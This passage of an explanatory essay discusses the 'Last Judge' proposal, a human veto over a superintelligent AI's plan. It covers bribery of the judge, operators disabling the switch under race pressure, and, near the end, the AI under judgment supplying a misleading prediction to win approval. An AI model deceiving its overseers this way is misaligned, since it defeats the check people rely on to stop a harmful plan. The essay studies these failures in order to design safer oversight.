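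He also doubts that earlier generations should be able to veto the future. If Americans in 1800 had been shown the United States of 2000, many would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge today might stop a good future for equally bad reasons. But without a judge, nobody would catch a design that worked as intended and still led to disaster.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, treats this as a trade-off between safety and the temptation to interfere. It suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the outcome and can't adjust the next version to their taste. It also suggests having the AI work out what the project's contributors would want on reflection, and using the result to approve or reject the plan for everyone.

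The second suggestion makes the check depend on the same sort of reasoning it is meant to check. *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* objects that a mistaken assumption about how to extrapolate a person's wishes could corrupt both the AI's aims and the judge built to catch the error. It adds that the switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it. Even careful people might disable a switch that kept stopping them, if they believed it was faulty and feared that a rival was about to launch something worse. It compares such a switch to a seat belt, which is useful unless it persuades the driver that crashes are harmless.

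A human judge moves the problem of who guards the guardians back a step, since somebody has to choose the judge and outsiders could threaten or bribe that person. But the judge has much less power than the decider, because the judge rules on only one plan and can't choose what replaces it. A small group could share the task, although if any member could stop the plan, each added member would raise the chance of a wrongful refusal.

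The harder problem is that the judge sees only a prediction, and the obvious source of that prediction is the AI being judged. A misleading prediction could persuade even a very wise judge to approve. The principals would need a forecast from a separately built system. They could also choose the judge by lot at the last moment from people they had already assessed, so that outsiders would have little time to reach that person. Rival powers would have to accept the same judge's answer too, because a team told not to launch would have a strong reason to override the judge if a competitor was preparing to launch.
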